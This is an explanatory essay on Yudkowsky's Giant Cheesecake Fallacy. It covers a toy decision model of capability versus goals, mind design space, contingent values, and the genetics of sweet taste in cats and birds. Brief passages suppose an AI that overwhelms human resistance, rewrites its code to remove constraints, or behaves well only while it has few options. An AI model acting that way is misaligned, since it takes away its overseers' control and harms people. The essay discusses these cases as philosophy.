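# The cheesecake example: could a superintelligence value things that humans do not?

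## What the cheesecake example says

The Giant Cheesecake Fallacy is the mistake of concluding that an artificial intelligence will do something just because it could, without asking whether it would want to. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, in his 2006 essay on how people misjudge it, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Oxford University Press published the essay in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković.

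The fallacy concerns forecasts about superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the most capable humans at nearly every kind of thinking. These forecasts usually start from what the machine could do. Yudkowsky objected that we can predict very little from a machine's abilities until we know what its goals are. Evolution and culture led humans to want particular things, such as company, fairness and sugar, and it isn't obvious that a mind with a different past would care about any of them.

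### The missing step

Yudkowsky imagines an enthusiast who reasons badly about superintelligence. The enthusiast says that technology will one day produce minds far beyond the human, and that the size of the cheesecake you can make obviously depends on your intelligence. The enthusiast concludes that a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. Yudkowsky says this argument "leaps directly from capability to actuality" and leaves out motive.

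The example works because the conclusion is silly. Hardly anyone wants a cheesecake the size of a city, so almost everyone notices the missing step. It is much easier to overlook when the speaker badly hopes for or fears the outcome.

Yudkowsky thinks there is a general reason for this. People evolved to predict other people, which they do by imagining themselves in the other's place, and they do the same with things that are not people, often against their own stated beliefs. He cites an experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, published in 1996. Their subjects said that God could be in many places and attend to many events at once. But when they retold or answered questions about stories in which, for instance, God saves people from drowning, they described a God who was in one place at a time and did one thing after another. Another group read the same stories with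 God replaced by Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering the whole earth. They humanised the computer too, though significantly less than the first group humanised God.

The experiment was about location and attention. It did not test whether people attribute their own motives to a machine, which the cheesecake argument depends on, so it is only suggestive. Still, if people can't keep in mind that a computer is in several places at once, it would be surprising if they did better with the idea that it might not want anything they recognise.

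### Two agents and three outcomes

Yudkowsky gave no formula, but the picture of choice that decision theorists ordinarily use locates the gap exactly. Write c for an agent's capability, and F(c) for the set of outcomes that the agent could bring about at that level. Extra capability never takes an option away, so F(c) can only stay the same or grow as c rises. The agent also has a utility function U, which gives every outcome a number, higher for the outcomes it prefers. It then picks the best outcome within reach:

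choice(c, U) = the outcome x in F(c) with the highest U(x)

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry on whether intelligence and goals can vary separately, describes much the same procedure with paperclips. A mind estimates how many paperclips a plan of action would produce, and searches for a plan with a high estimate.

Now take three possible outcomes and two agents. Call one the Baker and the other the Doctor.

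| Outcome | Baker's U | Doctor's U |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changes | 0 | 0 |
| A new medicine | 1 | 10 |
| A city-sized cheesecake | 10 | −1 |

(Each outcome is the whole result. Making the medicine *and* the cheesecake would be a fourth row.)

At low capability, the only feasible outcome is that nothing changes, so both agents choose it. At middle capability, F(c) also contains the medicine, and both agents make it. The Baker does so because it values the medicine at 1 and no change at 0. At high capability, F(c) also contains the cheesecake. The Baker switches to the cheesecake, which it values at 10, while the Doctor continues to make the medicine. Both agents' capability grew in exactly the same way, from one option to three, but only the Baker made a giant cheesecake.

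In these terms, the enthusiast reasons from "the cheesecake is in F(c)" to "the cheesecake is the choice". The inference would be valid with the further premise that U ranks the cheesecake above everything else in F(c). That premise is much stronger than "the agent likes cheesecake". The Baker, for example, likes medicine in the sense of preferring it to nothing, but stops making it as soon as something better becomes available.

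Somebody who watched the two agents only at the middle stage would see both making medicine and could not tell them apart. Real agents make many choices, which together reveal more than a single choice does. But good conduct from an agent with few options is weaker evidence about its U than it looks, because the agent never had the options that would have distinguished one U from another.

Capability does rule out some outcomes. If the cheesecake is not in F(c), no agent with capability c will make one, whatever it wants. Since F(c) never shrinks as c grows, the highest U an agent can reach never falls, so the agent does at least as well by its own ranking as it did before. But the result can get worse by another agent's ranking. When the Baker switches from medicine to cheesecake, the result rises from 1 to 10 on the Baker's scale and drops from 10 to −1 on the Doctor's.

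The model divides an agent into capabilities and goals. Yudkowsky is uneasy about this division, calling it "a useful slice but an anthropomorphic one". It works tolerably well for people, since one can ask how good a chess player is separately from whether she wants to win today. It works badly for natural selection, which produces wings and eyes but has no separate goal that one could replace without changing the rest of the process.

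His more general term is *optimization process*, a system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. He illustrates it with a lift to the airport in a strange city. The passenger doesn't know the streets, so he can't predict a single turn, but he can predict with confidence that the car will end up at the airport. He would make the same prediction if the driver had started from a different house, even though every turn would be different. So U can stand for the outcome that a process reliably reaches, and need not be anybody's wish. Forecasting that outcome still requires knowing U, just as predicting where the car will end up requires knowing the driver's destination, and knowing the car's speed doesn't help much.

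### Hopes and fears alike

After the joke, Yudkowsky gives three arguments that people make seriously and adds the missing premise of each in square brackets. The first is that a sufficiently powerful AI could overwhelm human resistance and wipe out humanity [and would decide to], so nobody should build one. The second is that a sufficiently powerful AI could develop medical technologies that save millions of lives [and would decide to], so people should build one. The third is that AI could become cheaper and better than people at nearly every job, including art and mathematics [and would decide to do those jobs], so people will have nothing left to do and will "starve or watch television".

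The first two arguments have the same gap in their reasoning but lead to opposite advice, so a reader who notices the gap in only one of them can learn something about his own bias.

Yudkowsky says these arguments commit the fallacy only when they are made "in isolation without supporting argument". He still thought AI could be dangerous, and the same chapter warns that mistakenly believing an AI will be friendly is an obvious path to catastrophe. Someone who first argues that a particular kind of system would have reasons to get rid of people, and only then predicts that it will, has supplied the missing premise about motive. That premise may be false, but the argument no longer commits the fallacy. Hopeful predictions need a motive too. A laboratory that sets out to build a machine for curing disease can suggest one, but it still needs evidence that the machine it built aims to cure disease.

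Later in the chapter, he finds the same gap in the objection that nobody can build a reliably friendly AI because a powerful one could rewrite its own code and remove any constraint. An AI that can change its motives does not necessarily want to.

A version of the chapter appeared in 2012 as *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, with a commentary by the philosopher Colin Allen. Allen (2012) took the fallacy to apply to "anyone who predicts strongly utopian or dystopian outcomes" from superhuman AI, and he took the chapter's overall message to be that people should be neither terrified of such AI nor naive about how hard it would be to make it nice. He is right that the fallacy covers both kinds of forecast, but "anyone" is too broad, because it includes the forecasters who did argue for their premise about the AI's motives.

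Allen's main objection is that Yudkowsky doesn't tell someone who wants to program a friendly AI where to begin. Yudkowsky advises engineers to choose the right target and to beware of systems that pass their tests and then fail in new conditions. Allen accepts this as a rule of thumb but compares it to a stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high. He complains that Yudkowsky cites no work later than 2004, though others had by then proposed fairly specific designs for well-behaved autonomous systems. He also complains that Yudkowsky asks readers to "flash forward" to superhuman intelligence without explaining how we would get there. Allen thinks the route matters because superhuman AI that grew out of self-driving cars might carry different risks from superhuman AI that grew out of military robots.

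This is a fair complaint about the chapter's larger ambition. In the terms of the model, Yudkowsky tells the engineer that everything depends on U but gives very little help with finding out what U is or how to set it. The complaint would not be fair to his account of the fallacy, because a test for bad arguments doesn't also have to explain how to build anything.

### Why "what will AIs want?" is a bad question too

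LessWrong wiki's *Giant cheesecake fallacy*, an old entry that retells the example for readers of the rationalist forum, calls asking "What will an Artificial Intelligence want?" "the natural mistake". The question seems the obvious next one once somebody accepts that motive matters, but it treats AIs as a single tribe with a shared character.

Yudkowsky's reason is that human minds are a small part of *mind design space*, the set of all possible minds. He pictures this space as a map. All humans fit into a tiny circle in one corner, inside a slightly larger circle for all biological life, and the rest of the map is minds in general. The map is part of a wider space of optimization processes. Natural selection belongs in that wider space but outside the map, because it designs things without being a mind.

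Yudkowsky argues from population genetics that human minds take up little of the space of possible minds, even though people seem very different from one another. If a complex organ needs ten genes working together, and half the population carries each gene independently of the others, only 1 in 1,024 members will have all ten (one half multiplied by itself ten times). Selection can barely act on an organ that works in about one body in a thousand. Complex machinery, including the brain's, can therefore evolve in a sexually reproducing species only if nearly every member has all the parts. People have almost entirely the same parts, tuned differently.

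AI designs are under no such pressure. Yudkowsky writes that any two of them might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. (People and petunias both use ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has not changed significantly in two billion years.) His essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* compares the word "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck. He puts the number of minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer at about two to the trillionth power, which is some 300 billion digits long. A claim that all minds do X then has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does X has that many chances to be true.

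This is a good argument against "all" and "none", but it supports much less than people sometimes think, because counting possible minds doesn't tell us how likely any of them is to be built. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but nearly every book in a library is readable because writers don't choose strings at random. Engineers don't choose minds at random either. Allen makes this point against Yudkowsky, arguing that engineers, like evolution, modify designs they received from the past, and that they start from a platform as well as a target. Yudkowsky has since granted something close to this. In *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares accept that any given way of growing an AI will make some preferences easier to instil than others. They don't find this reassuring, because they expect the easy ones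 to be strange and unintended. That expectation is a further claim about one method of building AI, and the wide range of possible minds doesn't establish it.

Yudkowsky remarks that nobody can say whether an arbitrary structure would bear a thirty-ton load, and civil engineers don't try to. They design a particular bridge that they can say will bear it. Likewise, nobody can say what AIs in general will want, so it is better to ask what a system built in a particular way would want, which may have an answer. Yudkowsky asks for forecasts that relate starting conditions to results, and suspects that storytellers avoid them because they would lose the audience.

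### A machine that does want cheesecake

Yudkowsky's original passage is about people who forget to ask what motive a superintelligence would have. He does not claim that it would value cheesecake, and any other absurd product of great ability would have worked equally well as his example. The current LessWrong entry, *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy*, by Vladimir_Nesov and Grognor, consists of little more than the quotation and adds nothing about what machines would like.

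The example has a second use if we suppose that the missing premise is true, and that a machine like the Baker ranks giant cheesecakes above everything else it could bring about. The forecast of a cheesecake-filled future is then sound. People may still feel that the machine is wasting itself, and that anything so clever ought to see how pointless cheesecakes are. But the machine's preference came from its history, just as the preferences of the people who find it ridiculous came from theirs. If the machine's wants are an accident, human wants may be too.

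No known text puts cheesecake itself to this second use, which comes from related arguments in Yudkowsky's later writing and in neighbouring philosophy. The nearest link is the LessWrong wiki's *Alien values*, a short entry which denies that any rule requires minds to value life, liberty or the pursuit of happiness, and which lists the cheesecake fallacy among related topics. Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument itself with a machine that wants tiny cubes of titanium. They observe that people can call the machine's goal arbitrary and the machine can say the same of theirs, but that trading insults doesn't change what either side will do.

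The same piece includes a similar example, in a dialogue between two imaginary intelligent birds. One of the birds loves vanilla bird seed. His taste isn't arbitrary in the sense of being up to him, since he can't decide to prefer chocolate. But it is arbitrary in the sense that nothing about vanilla compels every mind to like it, so he couldn't argue an alien into finding it delicious. People who call human values accidental usually mean that nothing compels every mind to share them, but listeners often think they mean that we can choose our values. A value can be an accident of history even if its holder can't drop it and doesn't want to.

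Philosophers had already compared food with ethics for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Gastronomic Realism*, Don Loeb describes the view that there are facts about how good food is, independent of what anyone believes, and says it seems implausible on its face, "even silly". He compares it with moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone wants or believes, which many people do not find silly. Anyone who thinks that cheesecake is merely a matter of taste but cruelty is not has to explain the difference.

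A *terminal value* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental value* is something it wants because it helps to get something else. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a man who learns carpentry because he needs a table and a neighbour who learns it because she enjoys it. Carpentry is instrumental for him and terminal for her. Someone who only saw them sawing couldn't tell the difference, but if each were given a table, only she would still have a reason to continue. The argument about accidents concerns terminal values. We can infer little about whether a machine and a person share any of these from the fact that both want electricity.

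The other distinction is about where a value came from. A *contingent value* is one that its holders would lack had their evolution or culture gone differently. A *convergent value* is one that minds with different histories would tend to reach independently. Both come in degrees, and how contingent a value seems depends on how far back one imagines the history changing. A value might survive any change of religion or government and still vanish if its holders' ancestors had not been social apes. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat human ideals as contingent on both the details of primate evolution and the accidents of which ideas later spread through human societies. They include even curiosity, which one might have expected any intelligent creature to share.

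Yudkowsky reports from the anthropological literature that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise. This agreement doesn't show that any mind would have these feelings, because, as in the argument about ten genes, all those people inherited the same machinery from the same ancestors. Evidence of convergence has to come from minds that developed the same feelings independently, and there are few such minds.

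### Three questions in one

"Would a superintelligence value what we value?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Whether other minds would want what humans want is a question of fact about minds and their origins. In the model, the answer depends on how much the function U differs between agents with different pasts. The idea of mind design space shows that some possible minds would want other things, which hardly anyone disputes. It doesn't establish what most minds would want, or most evolved minds, or the minds that people are likely to build.

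An alien or a machine that starts out wanting something different from what humans want might revise its U as it learns more and thinks longer. The considered U's that different minds reach might then agree even where their starting ones did not. Mathematics is an encouraging precedent. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's online essay *does your morality care what you think* supposed that distant aliens would write their numbers differently but still find that 2 and 3 make 5, and asked whether morality also converges wherever one starts.

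There is some evidence that reflection brings people together. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of leaded petrol. Legislators with quite different ideas about business and government came to agree on it once it was clear enough that lead was damaging children's brains. But the new knowledge could bring them together because none of them had wanted brain-damaged children to begin with. Two minds without such a shared starting point might remain exactly as far apart after learning the same facts. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that even among humans, perfect knowledge would settle only some disagreements.

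It is also easy to commit the cheesecake fallacy when arguing that reflection leads all minds to human values. Yudkowsky gives an example from the covers of old pulp magazines, where a monstrous insect from space carries off a woman in a torn dress. If asked why a giant insect would desire a human woman, the illustrator may answer that an advanced species would come to see that soft skin is nicer than a hard shell, and would re-engineer itself to like it. Perhaps it could, but an insect that likes shells has no reason to want the change unless it already has the preference that the illustrator was trying to explain. Anyone who makes this argument needs to explain what would start a mind without human values moving toward them.

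*Would what they want be good?* The answers to the other two questions don't settle this. Even if every evolved species favoured its kin and neglected strangers, the neglect would be no better for being universal. A value that arose only once, through a series of flukes on one planet, might still be worth having. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) raises the uncomfortable possibility that superintelligences might converge on values that are correct but unfriendly to human beings. Someone who hopes convergence will keep people safe is therefore hoping both that superintelligences will converge and that the values they converge on will be friendly to humans.

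Moral realists and their opponents will understand the word "good" differently. Realists believe there is a ranking of outcomes, W, that doesn't depend on anyone's U, so they can ask how the Baker's choice scores on W. Someone who denies that W exists can still ask whether humans, after careful thought, would approve of a world that other minds had shaped to their own taste. Humans could approve of such a world without wanting any of the things in it for themselves.

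## Why humans like cheesecake and some animals would not

Liking cheesecake is a very common preference, and scientists know a fair amount about its origins. Part of it dates back to animals that lived long before humans, and part comes from dairy farming and cooking.

The best-known account comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker's *How the Mind Works* (1997), which tries to explain why people enjoy pictures, music and stories when these don't obviously help anybody survive. Pinker proposed that the brain has pleasure circuits that respond to the sights, sounds and smells that healthy surroundings gave off in the past. People can work out what triggers these circuits, then purify and concentrate the triggers to get far more of them than nature provides. He says people evolved to take small pleasures in the sweetness of ripe fruit, the creamy feel of fats from nuts and meat, and the coolness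 of fresh water. They enjoy strawberry cheesecake because it supplies all of these at once, not because they evolved a taste for cheesecake itself. Pinker thought music worked in much the same way and called it "auditory cheesecake".

Biologists call this a *superstimulus*, meaning something that triggers an evolved response more strongly than what the response evolved for. The standard example comes from the animal behaviour researcher Niko Tinbergen. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill, and the parent brings up food. Tinbergen found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Pecking at a rod gets a chick no food, but the only long, thin thing with red on it in a nest is a parent's bill, so a crude response was enough to get chicks fed.

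Milk is an odd food for an adult mammal, because digesting its sugar, lactose, takes an enzyme called lactase, and most mammals, including most people, make little of it after weaning. Only about a third of the world's adults keep making it, a trait called lactase persistence, and the mutations behind it differ between Europe, East Africa and Arabia. These mutations spread among people who already kept milk animals, because dairying made the mutations useful. Cheese-making made dairy easier to digest for everyone else, because much of the lactose drains away with the whey and bacteria consume some of what remains. People in Europe and the Near East ate dairy food for thousands of years before lactase persistence became common there.

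Cato the Elder's farming manual, from the second century BC, has a recipe for a baked cake of cheese, flour, honey and egg. The peoples of the Americas had the same sense of taste as Cato, but they kept no dairy herds before Europeans arrived and so had no cheesecake. An Aztec would quite possibly have enjoyed a slice, but could hardly have wanted one. Predicting what people would like if they were offered it is different from predicting what they will make.

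### What a cat cannot taste

Not all animals taste sweetness. *Cats and Carbohydrates*, a review of how cats deal with carbohydrate, reports that cats do not distinguish sugared water from plain water. In recordings, the nerve that carries their taste signals responds to salt, sour, bitter and amino acids (the building blocks of protein) but not to sugar, which suggests that the tongue does not detect sugar.

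*Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2005) traces that indifference to a damaged gene. Mammals detect sweetness mainly with a receptor made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3, which must join to work. When the team read the cat's genes for both, the T1R3 gene looked normal, and the protein it codes for was 85 per cent similar to a dog's. The T1R2 gene, however, was missing a stretch of 247 letters of DNA. Cells read genes three letters at a time, and 247 isn't divisible by three, so the loss changes how all the later letters are grouped. If a cat's cells tried to build the protein, they would get 315 amino acids that resemble other animals' versions, then 40 that don't, and then an instruction to stop.

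The team next looked for signs that cats use the gene anyway. A working gene produces RNA copies of itself, but the team found none in cat taste tissue using more than seventy probes. An antibody for T1R3 labeled the cat's taste buds, while an antibody for T1R2 did not. The T1R2 antibody did label taste cells in rats, so the test could give a positive result. Six more unrelated cats, a tiger and a cheetah were all missing the same 247 letters.

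Dogs have an intact copy of the gene and like sweet things, so the cat's gene broke after the ancestors of cats and dogs separated. Li and colleagues could not tell whether it broke before or after the cat's ancestors stopped eating plants. If the diet changed first, the gene decayed because the animals no longer depended on it. If the gene broke first, a chance deletion may have helped push the cat family toward eating meat.

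Studies of other meat-eaters suggest that diet has a lot to do with whether a species can taste sugar. *Major taste loss in carnivorous mammals* (Jiang, Josue and colleagues, 2012) examined the same gene in twelve species of the order Carnivora, which includes cats, dogs, bears and seals. Seven of them had a broken copy, and all seven lived entirely on meat or fish. The breaks were in different places, which means the species lost the gene separately. National Geographic's *A lack of taste* describes the accompanying drinking tests. An Asian small-clawed otter, which has a broken copy, drank sugared and plain water equally often, while a spectacled bear, which has a working one, clearly preferred the sugared water.

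Counting species can exaggerate this kind of evidence. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2014), in *Massive Losses of Taste Receptor Genes in Toothed and Baleen Whales*, found broken sweet-receptor genes in all twelve whales they examined. But most of the taste genes they read were broken at the same spot in every whale, so the whales probably inherited the damage from a shared ancestor, which makes them closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

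Wolsan and Sato (2022), in *Role of feeding specialization in taste receptor loss*, therefore counted separate losses, and found eleven in Carnivora. They also predicted that species would lack the sweet receptor if they ate mostly meat, fish or shellfish, or swallowed food whole, and would have it if they ate plants, insects or a mixture. (Insects can contain a good deal of sugar.) The predictions were right for 38 of 43 species. The other five had kept the receptor even though their diets gave them little use for it. Wolsan and Sato suggest that not enough time may have passed for these species to lose it, or that its proteins may have other functions in the body. The predictions were not made blind, which makes their accuracy less impressive, since earlier studies had already published many of the genes.

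A wider survey, *Diversity and evolution of the vertebrate chemoreceptor gene repertoire*, found the T1R2 gene missing in 63 of 117 meat-eating mammals. It counted 17 separate losses on meat-eating branches of the family tree, against 6 on plant-eating branches and 2 on omnivorous ones. So a diet of meat makes the loss much more likely, but nearly half of these carnivores still have the gene. The giant panda eats bamboo, which contains little simple sugar, yet *The Bamboo-Eating Giant Panda (Ailuropoda melanoleuca) Has a Sweet Tooth* (Jiang, Josue-Almqvist and colleagues, 2014) found that pandas like sweet things and have a working receptor for them.

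The taste for sugar is therefore a contingent value. Cats have lost the receptor that their ancestors had. A contingent value can still be predictable, however. Someone who knew only what an animal's ancestors ate could guess fairly well whether it would like sugar.

The cat ignores sugar because no signal of sweetness reaches its brain, not because it dislikes sugar or has considered sweetness and rejected it. Cats respond strongly to some fats and amino acids, so a cat might well eat a slice of cheesecake for the cream. The cat and its owner would then be making the same choice for partly different reasons.

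### Hummingbirds got it back

Birds started in much the same position as cats. Baldwin, Toda and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sweet taste perception in hummingbirds*, searched the genomes of ten bird species and found no T1R2 gene in any of them. Alligators, close relatives of birds, still have one, so the loss probably happened among the meat-eating dinosaurs that birds descend from. Chickens show no preference for sugar, but hummingbirds live largely on nectar.

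The team suspected a related receptor. T1R3 also pairs with a protein called T1R1, and in most vertebrates this pair detects amino acids, which humans taste as savoury, or *umami*. Baldwin and colleagues put the genes for the pair from a hummingbird, a chicken and a chimney swift into cultured cells that give off light when a receptor responds. Swifts are the closest living relatives of hummingbirds, but they eat insects. The chicken and swift receptors responded to amino acids but not to sugar at any concentration. The hummingbird receptor responded to sucrose, glucose and fructose.

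The team swapped pieces between the chicken's T1R3 and the hummingbird's, and traced part of the change to 19 positions in the protein. The chicken's sensing region responded to sugar when it had the hummingbird's amino acids at all 19 positions and was paired with the hummingbird's T1R1. Smaller sets of the 19 did not have the same effect. Changes in the hummingbird's T1R1 also mattered, so the new taste must have involved many mutations.

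A receptor's response in a dish doesn't show what a bird likes, so the researchers also ran drinking tests. Erythritol, a sweetener with no food value, activates the hummingbird receptor, and captive ruby-throated hummingbirds drank as much of it as of sucrose. Aspartame tastes sweet to people but doesn't activate the hummingbird receptor, and the birds strongly preferred sucrose to it. They stopped drinking plain water within three or four licks, or about a quarter of a second, which is too fast to judge a drink by its effects after swallowing. The tests used only three or four captive birds, but wild hummingbirds in the Santa Monica Mountains behaved similarly. However, the wild birds rejected sucralose even though it activates the receptor, so something besides this receptor must also affect what they drink.

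*Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off* uses the genes of living birds to reconstruct the receptors of extinct ones and date the change. The common ancestor of all hummingbirds, which lived at least 22 million years ago, already had a receptor that responded strongly to sugar, but the earlier ancestor they share with swifts did not.

Songbirds evolved a similar ability to taste sugar independently. *Early origin of sweet perception in the songbird radiation* (2021) traces it to a single early change in the same savoury receptor. According to the Max Planck Society's *Songbirds like it sweet* (2021), few of the mutations match the hummingbirds', and the important ones are in the other of the receptor's two proteins. The songbirds' ancestors acquired the taste in Australia, before they spread around the world, and even species that don't depend on sugary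 food have kept it. More than 4,000 species, nearly half of all living birds, may owe their sweet taste to that one event, so they count as a single case, as the whales do.

The liking for sugar is contingent, but it has also evolved separately in several groups of animals that have a use for it. At least two groups of birds whose ancestors had no sweet receptor acquired one independently. Fruit flies also taste sugars, with receptors unrelated to those of birds and mammals. This is probably because all these animals burn sugar for energy, and many of them live among plants that provide it. Cats burn sugar too, but their prey contains very little of it, so they have little use for the taste.

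The convergence between hummingbirds and people is only rough. Both like sucrose, but only people like aspartame. The two may not even taste sugar the same way, since National Geographic notes that nobody knows whether a hummingbird can tell sweet from savoury. Birds and people are also not fully independent cases, because they inherited the same family of receptors, and the savoury receptor already signalled that food was worth swallowing. The bird mutations changed what triggers that receptor, but probably left the liking that follows much as it was. A creature from another planet would not share the receptors or the liking, and its cells might not run on sugar.

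### Ice cream and bear fat

For years Yudkowsky's favourite example of a superstimulus was ice cream. He said that nothing in the environment where humans evolved combined so much sugar, salt and fat. A reader on an internet forum objected that this was plainly false, and Yudkowsky conceded the point. Any hunter who found a beehive could have mixed honey with animal fat. Honey is 82 per cent sugar and animal fat is essentially all fat, so equal parts of the two contain 41 per cent sugar and 50 per cent fat, compared with about 20 per cent sugar and 10 per cent fat in ice cream. A mixture of 30 parts honey to 70 parts fat also has more salt than ice cream.

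The objection also counts against a simple reading of Pinker. If pleasure rose steadily with the amount of sugar and fat, people would prefer honey poured over lard to cheesecake. People seem to want some kind of balance. Another reader suggested, only as a hypothesis, that cold dulls sweetness, so people can eat more sugar before it becomes sickly.

Yudkowsky later used the honeyed fat as his own example, including in his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose that aliens study the ancestors of humans, work out that their bodies need energy and salt, and infer that their descendants will crave sugar, fat and salt. Asked to name a food that these descendants will enjoy, the aliens might well say raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes. That answer fits everything they know, but it isn't what people fill their freezers with. Yudkowsky concludes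 that someone who knew how an AI had been trained still wouldn't know what it would end up wanting. This conclusion assumes that training resembles evolution in the relevant way.

One blogger noticed that nobody had checked whether the bear fat tasted good. The blogger bought a jar from a firm in Vermont (rendered, because raw fat can carry parasites), added local honey and flaky salt, and served it with bread and crackers to fellow writers on a residency in California. The blogger gave it 6 or 7 out of 10. About ten people came, and six rated both the bear fat and ice cream out of 10 in a survey. Three rated ice cream higher, two rated the bear fat higher, and one gave both a 10. Both foods averaged 8.5.

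As the blogger said, this result is fun but very weak evidence. The tasters had chosen to come and try bear fat, a food new to them, and they were comparing it with ice cream from memory. The honey and salt were also better than the ingredients in most ice cream. Yudkowsky joked about his disobedient followers and remarked that the treat is not popular in supermarkets. He asked why nobody was betting on it as a business if a third of the people who try it like it better than ice cream.

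The obvious reason shops sell ice cream rather than bear fat is that nobody can farm bears. Supermarket shelves reflect what people can make cheaply as well as what they like, or, in the terms of the Baker and the Doctor, F(c) as well as U. One commenter noted that this could reverse Yudkowsky's argument. Suppose people prefer bear fat and eat ice cream only because cows are easier to keep. Then a richer and more capable humanity would switch to bear fat. The aliens would be right about what people do once people have the power to do as they like, which is exactly where Yudkowsky expects such predictions to fail.

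The scarcity of bear fat can't fully explain why people don't eat the aliens' dish. Lard, beef tallow and honey are cheap, and shops could sell them mixed and salted if people wanted that. Similar dishes exist, such as honey-baked ham, maple-glazed bacon and a sandwich of lard, honey and chestnuts that one commenter's father-in-law had eaten in the Alps, but ice cream is a more popular treat on a hot day than any of them. The tasting made it fairly plausible that the aliens' dish is nice, but Yudkowsky's argument can still hold, because it only requires that people like something else more.

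### How much could the aliens have known?

Several readers thought that Yudkowsky's aliens were lazy, and that they could have predicted sweetened cream without any great insight. Aliens who had watched humans tame animals would expect them to herd plant-eaters, since about nine-tenths of the energy is lost at each step from plants to plant-eaters to meat-eaters. They would expect milk to be a more efficient source of fat than slaughter, because the animal survives to give more. They would also expect humans to get sugar from crops rather than from wild bees. And if they fed somebody a bowl of pure fat, they would find that it makes people feel ill, whereas the fat in cream is in small droplets that mix with water and are easier to digest.

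Other readers replied that this is easy to say afterwards. The person who made the digestion argument admitted that he had thought of it only after learning firsthand what eating a lot of pure oil is like. A fair test would be to predict some other odd fact about the living world before looking it up, but nobody in the discussion tried. He answered that the aliens needn't predict everything a million years in advance. Thousands of years passed between the first herds and the first ice cream, and aliens who kept watching could have corrected their guesses.

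Much of this dispute goes away once we specify what the aliens are supposed to predict. To predict only that humans will want energy-rich food, they need to know just that humans are animals whose ancestors sometimes went hungry. The same prediction holds for cats and hummingbirds. Yet even this prediction has exceptions. People drink diet cola, and the hummingbirds drank erythritol. Both wanted a taste that normally comes with energy, and took it when someone supplied it without the energy. These exceptions are the best evidence here for Yudkowsky's worry, and they don't depend on the bear fat example.

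To predict that humans will want sweet and fatty food, the aliens also need to know something about the human lineage. The same prediction would be wrong about sweet food for cats. Research on carnivores suggests that a species' diet is a good guide to whether it likes sweet food, and the ancestors of humans ate fruit, so careful aliens should get this right. They could then predict that people would like ice cream, cheesecake and honeyed bear fat, but not which of them people would choose.

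To predict a cold, sweet dairy food, the aliens would have to foresee herding, sugar crops and some way of making ice. They would also have to know why people like their cream frozen. Yudkowsky says that the coldness doesn't match anything obvious in the ancestral environment. Pinker had suggested that it might match the coolness of fresh water, but he was explaining a dessert he already knew about. Even someone who understood human evolution perfectly would have trouble predicting which peoples would keep cows. However, milkshakes, gelato and frozen yoghurt are popular too, so the aliens could fail to predict ice cream and still predict something similar to a food that people buy.

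So the critics are right about sweet and fatty food, and Yudkowsky is right about ice cream. How much the difference matters depends on what happens if the forecast is slightly off. Aliens who wanted to keep humans alive would do well enough knowing that humans like energy-rich food. If they opened a dessert shop knowing only that humans like sweet and fatty food, they might stock bear fat that few people would buy. Yudkowsky is thinking of a machine powerful enough to get exactly what it likes best, so a rough description of its tastes could be true and still leave out what people most needed to know.

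### Sugar and deliciousness

A liking for sugar is an accident of ancestry, but the cat's case doesn't show that a dislike of cruelty is one too. A cat might be said to miss both the sugar and its deliciousness. The sugar is in the bowl despite the cat's broken gene, and a chemist can measure it. Unless the gastronomic realist is right, however, the cat isn't overlooking any deliciousness, because sugar is delicious only to creatures that like it.

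A moral realist can therefore grant that humans acquired their moral sense through a long series of accidents, since the sense of taste has a similar history and still detects sugar. Someone who rejects moral realism will reply that the wrongness of cruelty is more like the deliciousness of sugar than like sugar itself. The receptor studies can't settle this disagreement, because both sides would expect cats with a broken sweet-receptor gene to be indifferent to sugar.

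## Imagined beings who reason well and want strange things

A cat can't reflect on its indifference to sugar, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a creature with odd tastes could think hard about them. Writers on ethics and AI have imagined creatures that reason at least as well as people do but want things that people find absurd. If intelligence led every mind to human values, such creatures could not exist, or would give up their strange aims after enough thought.

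### The monster and the torn dress

The monstrous insect on pulp magazine covers is the opposite case, an alien with human tastes. Yudkowsky uses it to explain how people attribute their own wants to other minds without noticing. The illustrator probably didn't think about the insect's mind at all, and saw the sexiness of a woman in a torn dress as a plain fact about her, like her height, so he drew the monster wanting her. If he had reasoned that all minds are wired alike and that a giant insect would therefore find women attractive, somebody could at least have argued with that.

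Yudkowsky identifies this as the *mind projection fallacy*, the probability theorist E. T. Jaynes's term for mistaking a state of one's own mind for a property of the thing being thought about. Jaynes was concerned with knowledge, where people who call a phenomenon mysterious treat their own ignorance as a feature of the phenomenon. People can make the same mistake about attraction, because "she is sexy," unlike "she is tall," leaves out who is looking. In the notation used for the Baker and the Doctor, an outcome has a U only for some agent, and the illustrator has left out the agent.

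The example shows that the feeling of seeing a plain fact is poor evidence that there is one, because the illustrator had that feeling too. Like the cat's indifference to sugar, the example doesn't settle whether moral realism is true.

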